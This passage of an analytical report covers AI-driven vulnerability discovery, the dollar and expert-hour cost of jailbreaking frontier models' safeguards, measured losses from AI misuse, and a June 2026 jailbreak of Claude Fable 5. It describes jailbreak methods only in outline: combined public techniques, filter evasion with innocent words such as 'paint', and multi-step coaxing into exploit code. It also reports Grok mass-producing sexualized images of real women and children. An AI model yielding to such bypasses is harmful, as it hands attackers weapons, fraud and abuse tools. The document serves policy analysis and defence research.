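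The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Failing to supply a necessary security update can count as a defect. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of personal data, but businesses cannot claim. If criminals shut down a hospital through a software flaw, an injured patient might have a claim against the software's maker, while the hospital would have to rely on its contract. Much of the loss will therefore still fall on people other than the vendor. Both laws also largely exempt free software developed outside any business.

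The United States, by contrast, has loosened its requirements for software suppliers. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to make vendors liable when they failed to take reasonable precautions, but Congress did not pass such a law during Biden's term. Federal agencies did have to get written assurances from their suppliers that the software had been developed securely. In January 2026 the Trump administration dropped that general requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for.

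The European rules are too new to have produced results. The ban on selling products with known flaws may mainly speed up repairs, while liability gives vendors a reason to prevent flaws that nobody has found yet. If liability works, more products sold in Europe should move to safer programming languages.

### AI makes flaws cheap to find

The studies of depletion all assumed that searching was slow, skilled work, but that changed in 2026. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

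In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 more flaws in Firefox, over ten times as many as with the earlier model. After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

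The Firefox results suggest caution in concluding that a browser is running out of flaws, because a better searcher may still find many after another has found few.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
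| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the projects | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to the projects, and some of these may be false alarms.

Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patches in early September. Over the next two months, Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, and the projects patched about 208 flaws. At that rate, the projects would need more than three years to patch the flaws already reported, though they will reject some of those reports.

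Garrity's company, the security firm VulnCheck, draws a harsher conclusion. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 new fixes since September, but that number comes from a separate public ledger, which lists far fewer fixes than the dashboard. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that only part of VulnCheck's criticism held up. Neither source includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

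VulnCheck's claims about the quality of the reports are better supported. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their project. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A reviewer may confirm that a mistake exists while the maintainer knows that no attacker can reach it.

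### Who does the repairs?

Anthropic acknowledged in May that progress was now limited by how quickly people could check reports, write fixes and distribute them, rather than by finding flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic withholds them because attackers could use a published flaw before users have installed a fix.

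Companies can pay their own programmers to fix flaws. Businesses using a Claude product to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Much open-source software, however, depends on volunteers. The security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped work from September 17 to October 6 to give its volunteers a rest, following a similar break by curl (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). The team still published 34 flaws in September, its highest monthly total so far.

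Bug bounties have suffered for a related reason. AI can produce a plausible report in minutes, while a maintainer may need hours to check it. If a check takes one hour and one report in five is right, maintainers spend five hours checking for each real flaw they find. If bad reports reduce the share to one in 20, they spend 20 hours. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Better models can reduce the number of false reports, but they also produce many more true ones, and someone still has to fix each flaw. Unpaid maintainers do much of the checking and fixing, while the finder gets the credit or the reward.

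### Attackers can read the fixes too

AI also changes both sides of Rescorla's formula. When many people run similar models on the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws, which is a reason to report them quickly. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. But AI can also speed up attacks. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which leaves projects less time to release a fix.

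One such clue is the fix itself. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched once the fix is in the project's code, but users may have to wait for a new release, and some fixes never reach the versions people run. Bressers (2026) notes in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that such gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. The 629 patches on the dashboard are therefore only a rough guide to how many flaws users no longer need to worry about. The count may include fixes that haven't reached users yet, and it leaves out flaws that a project fixed before Anthropic sent its report. Anthropic also wrote in May that it was probably missing some fixes that projects had made without a public advisory.

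### What would show a shrinking stock?

The number of flaws that people find or fix cannot answer this, because it rises with effort even when the stock stays the same. A better test is to have two teams search the same version of a program independently and see how many of their findings match:

Estimated stock = flaws found by A × flaws found by B ÷ flaws found by both

Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and another finds 80. If 40 flaws are on both lists, the program has about 200 in total, and another year of repairs could remove most of them. If only 4 are on both lists, it has about 2,000. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will find the easy flaws. Two copies of the same AI model would hardly count as independent teams.

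Researchers could also run the same model on the same program every year, with the same computing power. The search effort, which the OpenBSD study did not measure, would then be constant. Repairs are working if the model finds fewer flaws in old code each year, but programmers are replacing the repaired flaws if it keeps finding as many in new code. Researchers should then search the old code with a newer model as well, to find out how many flaws the first one missed.

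Prices could help show how AI is affecting the supply of flaws if researchers tracked the same kind of exploit over time. Schechter earlier proposed an open market in reports of previously undiscovered flaws, where the price would indicate how much work it takes to find one. Exploits for well-maintained products should become more expensive, even when demand is steady, if AI is using up the supply, and cheaper if it only makes searching easier.

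## How much does it cost to break AI safeguards?

The price of an exploit roughly shows how hard a product is to attack, and researchers have begun to estimate similar prices for jailbreaks. If every AI model remains cheap to break, misuse will resemble spam, which attackers keep sending and defenders filter as well as they can. But if some developers can make their models expensive to break, the misuse of weaker models is partly a result of choices made by those models' developers.

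### Prices for four models

For FAR.AI's July 2026 test, Timm and colleagues combined publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. Attacks that did well on a few harmful requests went on to larger sets, ending with 72 requests in each of five fields. An attack had to succeed on more than three-quarters of a field's requests to count as universal.

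The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester's 500 attacks did far better, with 385 working on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Random search cost an average of $58 per jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These averages count near-copies of one idea as separate finds, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to find a single jailbreak and stop:

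| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

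The exact cost depends heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, but an attacker who skipped the cheap first round of tests would pay $954. The models rank in the same order either way.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. The bound is roughly the cost of finding a combination that works at that success rate. A larger test with no successes would have produced a higher figure, even though the models were no harder to break.

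The biology result is encouraging but less certain than it appears in the table. The automated graders missed about a third of the true successes in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67% and would not count as universal. But the graders can't have missed that many with every technique, because they recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3. The tester found none for Grok 4.5, so its developer had probably improved its biology safeguards, though the model remained easy to break in the other fields.

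All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, although they cite research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make capable models much less accurate.

### What stronger attackers have found

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often after only hours of expert work, according to OpenAI's system card. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, apparently without making it less capable.

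The experts had information that a criminal would not have. They knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and saw immediately what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the experts reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so this doesn't contradict its result. But it does show that the $14,200 bound is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would spend. At $150 an hour, eight hours of an expert's work would cost $1,200.

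Tests of GPT-5.5 also gave different results. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, but AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Claude Fable 5 did well in FAR.AI's test weeks after the American government restricted access to it over a cyber jailbreak, which Anthropic has since addressed, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

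Other researchers count single harmful answers, which are easier to obtain than a universal jailbreak. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran an automated attack on two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and no human expert. The attack drew 702 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,620 from Opus 4.8.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures. In November 2026, an attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 12 for an even chance of at least one success against Neon, and 50 against Astra. The difference matters most if the provider monitors for misuse, because an attacker using Astra must fail many more times without losing the account.

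### Minutes, hours and machines

Expert time measures the strongest defenses better than the cost of random search does. AISI's experts tested two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. At $150 an hour, the cost rose from $25 to more than $1,050. AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

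Safeguards improved much more slowly outside biology. Xander Davies of AISI reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, according to the *State of Jailbreaks* summary. One reason may be that misuse is easier to block in fields with few legitimate uses, whereas security testers need much of the same help as hackers.

AISI's figures end in 2025, and attacks have since become more automated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such methods spread, the cost of breaking safeguards will depend more on the price of computing than on hours of expert work.

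Defenders can also automate the search for attacks. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, which would cost more than $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Under the best attack OpenAI found, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards running, and none after OpenAI made repairs.

The next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra also did better than earlier models in tests where an attacker gets several attempts and the model must resist every one, even against attackers that OpenAI had not used to train it. This matters because a defense that only memorizes known attacks would fail against new ones.

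### What does a good defense cost?

Anthropic's published figures suggest that stronger safeguards need not cost a lot or drive customers away. If they did, a developer could reasonably leave its model with weak ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that refused 0.05% of real requests. Testers of that system found no jailbreak that made the model answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

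The newer system needed 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation. If that generation still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new classifiers add less than 1%. A company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would then pay about $8 million for the classifiers instead of $237 million.

However, a low average refusal rate can still leave some users frequently annoyed. If 1% of requests are about biology and all the refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the classifiers refuse 5% of biology requests. The 0.05% figure also predates Fable 5, whose biology classifiers Anthropic deliberately made stricter.

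Cyber safeguards seem harder to get right. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations but only 80.6% of the cyber ones. OpenAI could catch more by flagging more conversations, but that would also stop more people trying to fix software flaws.

Strong safeguards take time to build as well as money. Timm and colleagues think the strongest ones took more than a year of repeated testing and repair. A developer starting today can copy the published methods but will still need time to find the weaknesses in its own version.

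### The weakest model that will do

An attacker doesn't have to break the best-defended model. The cost of an attack is:

Attacker's cost = lowest price of breaking any model that is within reach and capable enough

Suppose there are four models. Model A has a capability of 90 and costs $20,000 to break, B has a capability of 80 and costs $15,000, C has 70 and costs $300, and D has 60 and costs $60. The table shows what an attacker would pay, and how this would change if C's developer raised the cost of breaking it to $15,000 or if somebody released an open-weight model with a capability of 75.

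| Capability the attack needs | Cost now | After C improves | After the open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $60 | $60 | almost nothing |
| 65 | $300 | $15,000 | almost nothing |
| 75 | $15,000 | $15,000 | almost nothing |
| 85 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

C's improvement makes one kind of attack 50 times as expensive but doesn't change the cost of the others. If D's developer made the same improvement instead, the cost of the easiest attack would rise only from $60 to $300, because attackers would switch to C. If A's developer doubled the cost of breaking its model, only the most demanding attack would become more expensive. The open-weight release would cancel C's improvement, because users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

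If all four models that FAR.AI priced could give equally useful help with a chemical weapon, an attacker would need to spend only the $102 it costs to break Grok's safeguards, and the stronger safeguards on Claude and GPT would make no difference. Those safeguards matter when an attack needs something that only the better-defended models can do.

This gives the developer of a capable but poorly safeguarded model unusual influence over everyone's safety, and at least one such developer seems to have improved quickly. In August 2026 F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, gave Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20, the lowest on its leaderboard. The earlier Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28. In the later ranking in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High came third with 93.31. The score measures something different from FAR.AI's test, and F5 Labs may have changed its attacks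 between the rankings. But a rise of that size suggests that the developer was able to fix the weakness seen in the summer.

### Who could afford it?

Almost anyone can afford the cheapest jailbreaks. Jailbreaking Grok costs $58 on average. A single British case of card-not-present fraud typically involved a loss of £132 in 2025, so a thief would recover the cost of the jailbreak with one typical fraud.

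A price of $14,200 per jailbreak would discourage most people acting out of curiosity or spite, but not a profitable criminal business. A gang that needed access all year would spend about $170,000 on jailbreaks if the developer blocked each one after a month, or about $740,000 if the developer blocked each one after a week. The counterfeit pill seller in the earlier example, with profits of $200,000 a month, could still pay the higher amount, though it would lose almost a third of those profits. If each jailbreak cost only $102 to find, the gang would spend about $5,300 a year even if the developer blocked them weekly.

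Governments could pay any of these sums. RAND estimates that each working cyber weapon costs $5 million to $15 million a year, hundreds of times the $14,200 bound.

Unlike the gang, someone planning a single attack with a biological weapon may need the jailbreak only once. Quick repairs would add little to his costs unless the developer made them before he had finished. The price would matter less to him than the skill required and the risk that the developer would notice his attempts and report him.

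Developers also compete with attackers for jailbreaks. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions in Codex Desktop, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). That is more than FAR.AI's lower bound, so an honest researcher might find the search worthwhile. But only the first finder could win the full reward, so later finders have less reason to report theirs.

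### Is the gap a choice?

Anderson's theory offers a simple explanation for the gap between the four models, since most victims of a chemical attack would not be the developer's customers. If this is right, two developers in July were saving themselves money and trouble while putting other people at risk.

McKenzie's argument could justify the gap if stronger safeguards did more harm than they prevented. Given the classifier figures, this is hard to believe for chemical and biological weapons, where known defenses now seem to cost little and turn away few honest users. The argument is stronger for cyber safeguards, which hinder security work. A fair test of McKenzie's view has to measure both how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they answer harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that scores models on both.

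For people who fear a catastrophe, the lowest price matters more than the average. The biology results are somewhat reassuring, since even the two weak models resisted FAR.AI's random attacks in that field. But a chemical jailbreak for $102 is alarming if the model's help is at all useful, and even $14,200 is a tiny obstacle compared with the harm a successful attack could do.

Rescorla's doubts about stopping skilled attackers fit AISI's results better than FAR.AI's. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan go further. They count jailbreaks as prompt injection, and argue that developers can block particular attacks but that general safeguards are impossible with today's models. They may well be right, but safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break can still stop most people who would misuse a model,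 provided that they can't switch to a similar model without safeguards.

The evidence so far suggests that even the best defenses can be broken, but some are harder to break than others, so the comparison with spam is only partly right. Developers seem to have chosen to leave the weak models open to well-known attacks, but nobody seems to have worked out how to make the strong models withstand AISI's experts.

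Tracking the lowest cost of breaking any model at a fixed level of capability would settle the matter. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as developers release new models. It should keep running the July attacks so that prices remain comparable, and add attacks that adapt, since developers will learn to block the old ones. If the lowest price rises to thousands of dollars and stays there for several years, developers were neglecting safeguards only temporarily. If the best-protected models become much more expensive to break while others still cost about $100, some developers are tolerating a loss they could prevent. If automated attacks can break the best-protected models for a few dollars of computing instead of hours of expert work, jailbreaking will have become much more like spam.

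## How large are the losses from AI misuse, and who bears them?

A jailbreak that costs $102 matters only if people use it to do harm. Good statistics would count separately the losses from attacks that needed a jailbreak, from misuse that safeguards were never meant to stop, and from crimes in which AI's role is unknown. Victims can rarely tell which kind they suffered, so most measured losses belong in the last group.

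### What Americans told the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from people who have lost money online. Its report for 2025 was the first in 25 years with a section on AI, as SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) notes. PPC Land gives the totals, from which the averages and shares follow:

| | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
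| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $0.9 billion | $39,900 |
| Share that mention AI | 2.2% | 4.3% | – |

Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. These scams tend to be expensive for victims, so the higher average loss doesn't show that AI makes thieves more productive.

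The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. The count may miss the most convincing fake videos, because victims may never find out that the videos were fake. The FBI accepts that its figure may be too low, and SecureWorld calls it a floor. The count probably also includes some scams that didn't use AI, since a victim may wrongly blame AI or mention it because the fake investment was in an AI company.

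Americans reported losing more than $17.7 billion to online fraud of every kind, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. AI may have played a part in either about 5% or most of those losses.

### Breaches in Japan

Japanese companies must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it, so their regulator relies less than the FBI does on victims choosing to come forward. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, compared with 10 a day in September.

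Attacks may have increased less than reports did. If criminals break into one cloud provider and take data belonging to 50 of its customers, the regulator may receive 50 reports. *Double Trouble* describes such incidents as increasingly common. However, Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. The total of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population because it includes many people more than once.

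Other counts differ widely. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) reports only 193 incidents in all of October, though that was also more than double September's number.

None of these figures shows how many attackers used AI. Experts think many did, but a company whose data has been stolen can seldom tell whether a person or a model found the way in. The reports also count incidents and people rather than dollars, so their totals can't be added to the FBI's dollar figures.

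### The Grok images

The best-documented misuse of an AI product is the mass production of explicit pictures with Grok. It grew rapidly after December 23 and 24, 2025, when xAI, which develops Grok, added a button that let users of X edit any picture on the network, including other people's. Users particularly targeted women and children. The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

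X and xAI told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on December 28. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images over the next 11 days, from December 29 to January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million for roughly the same period, also starting after December 28.

On January 8 xAI blocked such requests to the @Grok account, which replies publicly on X, and on January 14 it extended the block to other versions of Grok. By the higher estimate, Grok made about 270,000 of these images a day. If the pace was steady, xAI would have prevented about 2.2 million of them by switching off image editing at the end of December.

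The companies' own numbers were much smaller. By March 6, X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. If only 1% of the 3 million images showed Canadians, there would have been 30,000 such images. User reports will always miss most of this abuse, because a woman may never learn that a picture of her exists. xAI also had no reliable way to count the images people made in its separate app.

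The commissioner took no position on the total, but the AI-generated description in OECD's *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says the commissioner found "millions" of images. It also refers to "mandated corrective actions", but the commissioner cannot impose penalties or compel a company to do anything, as JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) explains. Anyone who compiles totals from such databases should check the original findings first.

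It is also unclear how many of the images required a jailbreak. X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who got past the filters with innocent words such as "paint" and "floss". But in its own privacy assessment, xAI had rated the occasional creation of sexualized deepfakes as a low risk and had not separately examined @Grok, where most of the problems occurred.

The later restrictions seem to have helped, though some of the decline may have come from users losing interest. The nonprofit AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half the Grok images it sampled around the end of December, but in only about 10% by mid-January. X reported that violations had fallen by about half but did not give the commissioner the starting figure.

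### The cases developers catch

Some developers publish accounts of misuse they have stopped, such as Anthropic's September 2026 report on cases from the previous nine months. These accounts are the best source on whether a criminal used a jailbreak, because the company has the conversation. But they include only the cases the company detected and chose to describe, and they leave out misuse of open-weight models. Developers also seldom learn how much money a scammer went on to steal, so hardly anybody can match victims' losses to what users asked a model to do.

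### Who pays in three cases?

Suppose a man sees an online advertisement with a fake video of a well-known investor recommending a trading site. He transfers $40,000, about the average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints. In the United States, he will probably bear the whole loss, because the federal rules on unauthorized payments generally don't cover a transfer he made himself. Under Britain's refund rule, his bank and the recipient's bank would normally split the cost if the money went to a British account. In both countries, the platform that showed him the advertisement pays nothing, and neither does the developer of the video model, which may be impossible to identify.

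In the second case, criminals use an AI agent to break into a retailer and copy the records of 100,000 customers. The breach costs $2 million in investigators' fees, repairs and lost business. The retailer's insurance pays up to $1 million after the first $250,000, so the retailer and the insurer each lose $1 million. If each customer spends 15 minutes changing passwords, and that time is worth $5, the customers lose another $500,000 in total.

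| Who bears the loss | Fraud, American victim | Fraud, British victim | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or company attacked | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Banks | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Insurer | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| The retailer's customers | – | – | 20% |
| Online platform | 0% | 0% | – |
| AI developer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*The intrusion figures are assumptions, chosen to show how a loss divides.*

The external share of these losses depends on who could have prevented them. It is 100% for the AI developer in every column. It is 60% for the retailer at first, but less in the long run because the insurer will raise the retailer's premium. Britain's cyber agency found that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen this autumn. For attacks like those, the retailer's incentives may matter more than the developer's.

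In the third case, a woman posts a holiday photograph on X, and a stranger uses Grok to turn it into a sexual image. No bank or insurer compensates her. The commissioner lists damage to reputation, lost jobs and blackmail among the risks to victims. X pays moderators to delete such images, and xAI pays engineers to improve its filters, but these costs are small compared with the harm a victim may suffer.

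She at least knows which company made the tool, because @Grok posted the image in public and X and xAI belong to the same corporate group. X and xAI told the commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner disagreed because the companies had built the tool and ran it as a business, but this finding brings her no money.

### Are developers starting to pay?

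The Grok affair has created some financial risk for Grok's owner, SpaceX, which bought xAI's parent company in February 2026. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). That is about €150 for each of the estimated 3 million images, enough to pay for a good deal of prevention. However, SpaceX may not end up paying that much, and any fines would go to governments.

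Regulators have been slow. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation of X in January and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company reply before making a final one. The European Commission is also investigating. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce those it has.

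Samra, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, thinks the Canadian decision suggests that developers may be held responsible for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. If courts elsewhere agree, developers' share of such losses could rise quickly.

OpenAI faces more lawsuits, but most concern other kinds of harm. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued it in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The examples include encouraging suicide and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and collecting children's data. In these cases the victim is usually the person using ChatGPT.

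The states rely on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. These laws suit victims who are customers, because a customer can say that a company's advertising misled her. A stranger defrauded by a scammer using ChatGPT may never have seen that advertising. The suits do extend to some outsiders, because they allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

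OpenAI replies that it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. Courts have not yet ruled on the claims against OpenAI, but plaintiffs won $942 million on similar claims against Meta, so the legal threat is serious.

California's suit of November 16 uses a different legal theory, public nuisance, which covers harm to the public and so doesn't depend on misleading a customer. But the case, as described in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), is about AI models that acted on their own without proper safeguards, which is closer to an accident than to misuse.

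Insurers are trying to avoid some of these losses. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional general liability clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. A business whose policy includes such a clause might have to pay the damages itself if its chatbot injures someone. A developer that lost cover would have a stronger incentive to prevent harm, at least for losses up to the value of its assets.

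AI exclusions are harder to apply to an intrusion like the retailer's, because the insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies. In most break-ins, nobody can prove that the attacker used AI.

### Why is there no misuse rate?

The card industry can calculate its fraud losses per $100 spent because every purchase has a price and a disputed payment remains linked to the purchase. A chatbot conversation has no comparable dollar value. AI developers could instead report misuse per million conversations, but that rate would depend on how thoroughly they looked for misuse.

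Suppose two developers each handle a billion conversations a month, and for each developer 100,000 of them are malicious. One detects 80% of these and reports 80 cases per million conversations. The other detects 10% and reports 10 per million, so the less careful developer looks eight times safer.

Outside reviewers could avoid this problem by examining a random sample of each company's conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of a million would contain about 100 malicious ones, give or take 20. An AI model could do most of the reading, with strict protection for users' privacy. But reviewers would still miss malicious requests that look innocent and wouldn't know what harm followed.

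Police could estimate how much fraud involves AI by sampling solved cases. They could pick 400 at random, search the offenders' devices, and record whether the offenders used AI, which model they used, and whether they needed a jailbreak. If 80 of the 400 had used AI, the true share among solved cases would probably be between 16% and 24%. If solved cases resemble the rest, and losses are similar in cases with and without AI, then 20% of the $17.7 billion in fraud would be about $3.5 billion.

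Even that figure would overstate the harm AI does, since many of these thieves would have stolen the money anyway. If they would have stolen 90% of it without AI, then AI added only about $350 million. Estimating the amount AI added requires comparing these thieves with similar criminals who didn't use it.

It is already possible to estimate a rough rate of misuse for images. AI Forensics could sample @Grok's pictures because the account posts them publicly, and it could do so again after the rules changed. Its measure was crude, since a picture of someone in a swimsuit may be harmless, but xAI could not produce even a crude measure for its separate app. A developer that keeps suitable records could let outsiders sample private use in the same way.

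### Which position do the figures favor?

The Grok images support Anderson's argument, because only the companies could have prevented most of the harm, and it fell almost entirely on other people. The commissioner also concluded that the companies could probably have prevented it with a safer tool "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits". If that is right, McKenzie's defense of tolerated losses fails, because prevention would have burdened honest users little. But this was a judgment about one product, and other developers may have taken more care.

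The fraud figures fit McKenzie's and Rescorla's arguments at least as well. If the FBI's count were complete, perfect safeguards on every AI model would prevent at most 4.3% of reported losses, and better checks by banks might prevent more. But the true share could be several times higher. None of these counts can be used to estimate the danger of a rare catastrophe.

The evidence slightly favours Anderson, mainly because developers seem to bear so little of the loss in all three cases. A police sample could easily change that. If it showed that most thieves who use AI rely on open-weight models, or on ordinary requests that no sensible safeguard would refuse, making the developers of hosted models pay would prevent very little fraud.

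## Who decides which jailbreaks are acceptable?

Expert testers can break even the best-defended models, so somebody has to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

### The suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that in April the company had judged a model of similar ability too good at finding software flaws for general release. Fable was therefore suitable for general release only if its safeguards worked.

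Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. The security expert Katie Moussouris read third-party research on bypassing them and described it in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known flaws and asked for a security review. Fable refused at first, but they used a manual process with several steps to get it to write scripts for testing whether a patch worked. Anthropic says that in one case in Amazon's report, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

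PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the White House on Friday, June 12. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the company now needed a license to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

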